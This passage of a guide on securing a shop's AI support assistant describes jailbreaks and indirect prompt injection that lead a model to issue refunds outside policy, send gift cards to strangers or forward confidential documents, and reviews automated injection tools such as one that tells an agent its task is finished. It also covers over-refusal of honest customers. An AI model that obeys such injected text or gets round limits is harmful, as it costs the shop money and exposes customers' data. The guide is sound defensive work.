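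The old package opens email attachments and has a published flaw. There is also no limit on how many messages a customer can send. If each message costs the shop 1p, a program that sends one every second would add £864 a day to the bill.

### What the news changes

The team rates each threat by its impact and checks whether the response on file still works.

| Threat | Impact | Before the news | After the news |
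| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refund outside the rules | High | Closed | Open |
| Gift card to a stranger | High | Closed | Open until tested |
| Offensive or dangerous reply | Medium | Closed | Open |
| Another customer's order | High | Open | Open |
| Payment key | High | Open | Open |
| Script in the dashboard | High | Open | Open |
| Old package | High | Open | Open |
| Huge bill | Medium | Open | Open |
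| Double refund | Medium | Open | Open |
| Wrong advice | Medium | Closed | Closed |
| System prompt | Low | Closed | Closed |

Only the top three rows change, because only their responses relied on the model to obey or refuse. The impact ratings stay the same, because the jailbreak doesn't make any of these results worse. The gift card row is uncertain, because the published jailbreak needs a conversation and someone who plants an email may never see a reply. The team reopens that row anyway and keeps it open until it has tested the technique in emails.

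The team starts with the two most urgent problems, which are unrelated to the jailbreak. It cancels the payment key within minutes because the key is usable now, and it switches off the lookup tool, which has been exposing real customers' addresses for a month. The refund function isn't live yet, so its problems can wait until the afternoon.

### What the refund threat could cost

The team assumes that 50 hostile customers a month make 20 attempts each, with a 2 per cent chance of success per attempt. If the attempts are independent, each customer has a 1 − 0.98^20 ≈ 33 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, so about 17 of the 50 would succeed.

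The loss depends on the limits in the code:

| Limit in code | What successful customers do | Refunds a month | Loss a month |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One refund per customer, up to £50 | Stop after one | 17 | About £830 |
| £50 per refund, any number of refunds | Keep trying, with the same 2 per cent chance | 20 | £1,000 |
| £50 per refund, any number of refunds | Repeat the words that worked, which work every time | 186 | About £9,300 |
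| None | Ask for as much as they like | Any number | Up to £600,000 |

Without a limit in the shop's code, the only limit on refunds is the service account's £20,000 a day. The £9,300 in the third row shows how much depends on the independence assumption. A customer who finds an approach that works will probably use it again, so a limit on the number of refunds matters as much as a limit on their size.

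The 2 per cent is also a guess, and a new jailbreak could make it far too low. If all 50 hostile customers got one £50 refund each, the loss would be £2,500. Publicity might also attract 500 hostile customers instead of 50. The team therefore limits automatic refunds to a total of £500 a day, about twice what honest customers normally receive.

### The controls

The team rewrites the refund tool so that the model supplies only an item and a reason from a short list. Ordinary code does the rest:

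1. It takes the customer's identity from the login.
2. It checks that the customer bought the item, that it arrived within the last 30 days and that the shop hasn't already refunded it.
3. It looks up the price the customer paid.
4. If the price is £50 or less, the customer has had no automatic refund that month and the daily limit allows it, the code refunds the original card.
5. Otherwise it passes the request to a member of staff.

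A jailbreak can still make the model record "arrived damaged" for a pan that the customer has admitted is fine. But with these limits in place, the jailbreak gains the customer little more than lying about the pan would, since a lie could get the same £50. Human support staff often have to take claims of damage on trust too.

For emails, the team uses one of the designs that limit what a fooled model can do. A separate model without tools reads each email and returns only an order number and a type of complaint. A customer who wants a refund has to log in and ask for it, because an email address doesn't prove who sent the message.

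The remaining fixes are ordinary software work. The lookup tool gets the same ownership check as the refund tool. The team puts a new payment key on the server and searches the provider's records for unauthorised refunds made with the old key. It also changes the dashboard to display replies as plain text and updates the old package. Each customer can send up to 40 messages a day, and if the model's daily bill reaches £100, a contact form replaces the chat window.

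Preventing double refunds takes slightly more care, because two requests for the same item could arrive together and both pass the check for an earlier refund. The code therefore gives each item's refund a unique reference, and the payment provider ignores a second request with the same reference.

An output filter catches some offensive or dangerous replies. The shop accepts the rest of that risk.

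### Testing actions as well as words

Microsoft advised adding Skeleton Key to red teaming with a tool such as PyRIT. According to the *PyRIT* documentation, the tool can run multi-turn attacks against a web application as well as a bare model. The tester gives it a goal, such as getting a refund that the rules exclude. An attack strategy turns the goal into messages, which converters reword, translate or encode, and a scorer evaluates the replies.

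The team adds the new jailbreak as a strategy and varies it, because the model's host may already have blocked the exact published prompt. Some versions change the cover story, others spread the request over more messages, and a few put the request in an email.

PyRIT's scorers evaluate what the assistant writes, but the shop also needs to know whether money moved. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (June 2026) found that PyRIT doesn't natively model authorisation or tool execution. The gap may have narrowed since, as Rubinlake's *PyRIT Assess* lists new versions in July and September.

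The team avoids the problem by testing a copy of the application with made-up customers and a fake payment provider. After each conversation, a short program checks which tools the model called and what the fake provider paid. The team counts harmful actions separately from harmful words, because an assistant can refuse a request after it has sent the money. It can also promise a refund that the code then blocks. No money moves, but the promise could mislead an honest customer.

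Microsoft's *Introducing RAMPART and Clarity* describes RAMPART, a newer tool that builds on PyRIT and suits this kind of check. Developers write tests from their threat model and run them whenever the code changes. The tests can examine tool calls and side effects, and a developer who adds a tool can add its test in the same change.

RAMPART can also repeat a test and pass it if the assistant behaves safely in, say, 80 per cent of runs. That threshold may be acceptable for the assistant's tone, but it is far too low for the forbidden actions. An attack that works one time in five would pass the test, and a customer who tried it 20 times would almost certainly succeed at least once. The sample settings in *Securing Your AI Agents Before They Ship* (vsriramdas, 2026) have a similar weakness. They allow no critical findings, but otherwise require the defences to hold only a little more than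 70 per cent of the time. The shop's release test fails if a forbidden action happens even once.

The team also needs to know whether the defences turn away honest customers. *TACT-Bench* pairs its hostile gift card request with an honest one from the same customer about the same order. The shop writes 100 such pairs. An assistant that refuses both requests in a pair is secure, but it doesn't help honest customers.

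### What 300 clean trials show

The team runs 300 trials of the new jailbreak against the rewritten application, and none produces a refund outside the rules. If the true success rate were 1 per cent, the chance of 300 failures in a row would be 0.99^300, or about 5 per cent. At 95 per cent confidence, the true rate could therefore still be as high as about 1 per cent. At that rate, 50 hostile customers making 20 attempts each would get about nine bad refunds a month, worth £455.

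Bringing the limit down to 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 trials. At 6p per conversation, they would cost £180, which is cheap because a program checks the payments. A 20-trial test, however, will catch an attack with a 2 per cent success rate only a third of the time. The team therefore runs a short test after each change and the full 300 trials every night.

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and that real attackers use the same mix of attacks. But the team tried 30 versions of the jailbreak ten times each. A version that failed all ten times could still have a success rate as high as about 26 per cent, and an attacker who finds the best version will keep using it.

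### Many attacks, few techniques

*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied two automated tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, that learn to write indirect prompt injections. Developers can train a model to resist the attacks that such a tool finds. The tool that finds more attacks may not produce the better defence, because a large collection of attacks may contain only a few techniques.

In the main comparison, both tools attacked Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 560 practice tasks. The researchers then retrained the model on each tool's successful attacks and tested it with three kinds of attack it hadn't seen.

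| | PISmith | RL-Hammer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Practice tasks broken | 68.75% | 33.39% |
| Successful attacks collected | 7,132 | 4,282 |
| Test tasks hijacked by the most effective new attack | 47.5% | 27.5% |

PISmith broke twice as many tasks as the other tool but produced the weaker defence. He et al. think this is partly because the tools reuse a few techniques, such as telling the agent that the user's task is already finished. Both tools encourage variety, but they reward new wording rather than new techniques. When the researchers sorted the successful attacks by technique, they found that both tools' collections of attacks soon stopped helping to explain attacks from an unseen family.

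The result is less solid than it looks from the percentages. There were only 40 test tasks, so the rates represent 19 and 11 hijacked tasks. Zorz (2026) points out in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that the researchers chose tasks on which simple attacks had already beaten the unprotected model. PISmith's attacks gave the weaker defence in three of the four combinations of model and training method, but in two of those the difference was only one or two tasks.

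PIPETTE, He and colleagues' own system, gives the attacking tool an extra reward for techniques it hasn't used before. Attackers who could adapt over about 250 attempts hijacked the retrained models on at most 10 per cent of the same 40 tasks. The retrained Qwen3-4B also completed 64.95 per cent of ordinary tasks, slightly more than the original's 61.86 per cent.

The shop doesn't train models, but its tests could have the same problem. *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) recommends reporting how many different techniques succeed alongside the success rate. The team sorts its 30 versions and finds that 24 use the same false claim of authority. It replaces most of those with other approaches, including the policy arguments that worked for Nakash and colleagues.

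### Logging and monitoring

Until now the shop has logged only errors and slow responses. Microsoft describes an attack that such logs would miss because nothing crashes. A research agent reads a web page with hidden instructions and passes the instructions to an email agent, which then forwards confidential documents to outsiders.

For each step of a conversation, the shop decides to record:

- who was logged in, the time, and an identifier that links all the messages in the conversation
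- the full prompt, with the source of each piece of text
- the model's reply
- every tool call, with its arguments, the permissions in force and the result
- the versions of the model and the system prompt

The shared identifier lets the team follow a jailbreak that takes several turns.

Customers will put personal details in their messages. The Cloud Security Alliance recommends a similar minimum record and advises companies to protect it as an archive of sensitive data. Microsoft's *Observability for Generative AI and agentic AI systems* recommends deciding in advance what to keep and for how long. The shop removes card numbers, deletes the logs after 90 days and lets only two people read them.

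The team also wants alerts for unusual behaviour. Honest customers get about 13 automatic refunds a day, so an alert at 30 a day would catch a trick that spreads on social media but miss 17 bad refunds scattered over a month. A better warning sign is a refund that follows several refusals on the same account, because at a 2 per cent success rate most attackers fail many times first.

One success measure in Microsoft's *Complete AI threat modeling* is detecting misuse through logs rather than mainly through user reports. This matters for refunds because a customer who gets an improper refund is unlikely to report it.

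Logs can also show whether a viral screenshot is real. Fast Company's *No, McDonald's AI bot didn't go rogue* reports that McDonald's found no evidence that its bot had written code for customers, according to a person familiar with its investigation. A Chipotle spokesperson said that a similar viral post about Pepper, the company's customer service bot, was fake and that Pepper doesn't use generative AI.

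### Stopping the assistant

According to TechInformed's *Microsoft publishes prompt abuse playbook for enterprise AI*, Microsoft's guidance on threat modelling is followed by a separate guide to detecting and investigating misuse. Microsoft advises companies to stop the harm during an incident before they understand its cause. Microsoft's *Incident response readiness for AI systems* sets a target of at least one containment measure that staff can carry out within 60 minutes of declaring an incident.

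The shop builds three switches, all outside the model:

- Refunds off: the refund code sends every request to staff, and the assistant keeps answering questions.
- Assistant off: customers see a contact form.
- Account off: the payment provider blocks the service account, which works even if someone has stolen the key.

An instruction in the system prompt to stop issuing refunds wouldn't count as a switch, because a jailbroken model might ignore it.

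Any support supervisor may turn refunds off without asking permission. If the alarm is false, staff have to handle about 13 refunds by hand that day. If the supervisor waits an hour during a real attack, the shop can lose up to £500 under the new limits, or £20,000 under the old ones.

Microsoft divides the repair into three stages. For the shop, they might look like this:

1. In the first hour, a supervisor turns refunds off and cancels any payments that the provider hasn't sent yet.
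2. Over the next 24 hours, the team searches the logs for other versions of the attack and blocks those too.
3. In the following days or weeks, the team fixes the cause and adds the attack to its nightly tests.

Blocking known phrases is useful in the first hour, but Microsoft considers it a losing strategy in the long run. Microsoft also recommends a watch period after each stage. The shop decides to end each watch period only after 14 days without a similar attack succeeding, and to rehearse an incident once a year.

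### The decision to release

On Thursday the team postpones the launch by a week. The code limits are ready, but the package update and the wider tests are not. The shop will launch when it meets these conditions:

- No forbidden action occurs in any test.
- The assistant completes at least 95 of the 100 honest refunds.
- Someone who didn't build the system can reconstruct three test refunds from the logs alone.
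- A supervisor can turn refunds off within five minutes.
- The head of customer service accepts the residual risk in writing.

The condition about logs follows Microsoft's view that a system may not be ready if its owners can't reconstruct what an agent did.

The head of customer service decides whether the residual risk is acceptable by comparing it with the benefit. The assistant should handle about 400 small refunds a month, saving £4 of staff time on each, or £1,600 in total. The function is worth having if bad refunds total £830, as the team originally estimated. If all 50 hostile customers succeeded, the shop would lose £2,500 and be better off without the function. The break-even point is £1,600 ÷ £50 = 32 bad refunds a month. The shop will turn the function off if it confirms more than 32 in a month, although some fraud will go unnoticed.

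### Microsoft's development lifecycle for AI

A company can draw on published guidance for some of these steps. On 3 February 2026, Microsoft announced that it was extending its Secure Development Lifecycle, the practices its teams follow when they build software, to cover AI. The new guidance covers six areas.

| Area | The shop's version |
| --- | --- |
| Threat modelling | The diagram, the forbidden actions and the threat table |
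| Observability | Logs that connect every refund to a conversation |
| Memory protections | Emails and saved conversations that only the right customer's sessions can use |
| Agent identity and access by role | A separate payment account for the assistant, which can only issue refunds |
| Model publishing | A record of the exact model version, since the shop doesn't publish models |
| Shutdown | The three switches |

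Microsoft's announcement of RAMPART describes testing as part of everyday development, although testing isn't a separate area on this list. The lifecycle also has six broader principles: research, policy, standards, practical help for engineers, cooperation between disciplines, and continuous improvement. Microsoft calls the lifecycle a way of working rather than a checklist, so a small shop would have to work out most of the details itself.

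### When to reopen the review

The shop will review the threat model again if:

- the host changes the model, or the shop changes its settings
- a developer adds a tool, a source of text or a new place where replies appear
- someone raises a spending or refund limit
- a researcher publishes a new type of jailbreak, or a flaw in a package the shop uses
- the logs show a forbidden action, or bad refunds pass 32 in a month

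Software can help with the reminders. Jedrzejewski and colleagues propose automatically regenerating the threat model whenever a team adds a component, then having people review the result at their next session. Clarity, which Microsoft released with RAMPART, keeps a project's design decisions and list of possible failures in linked documents and prompts the team to revisit one when another changes.

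A change to a limit is easy to overlook because it may involve only one number in a settings file. If a manager raised the refund cap from £50 to £200 for Christmas, 50 hostile customers could take up to £10,000 a month under the per-customer limit, instead of £2,500.
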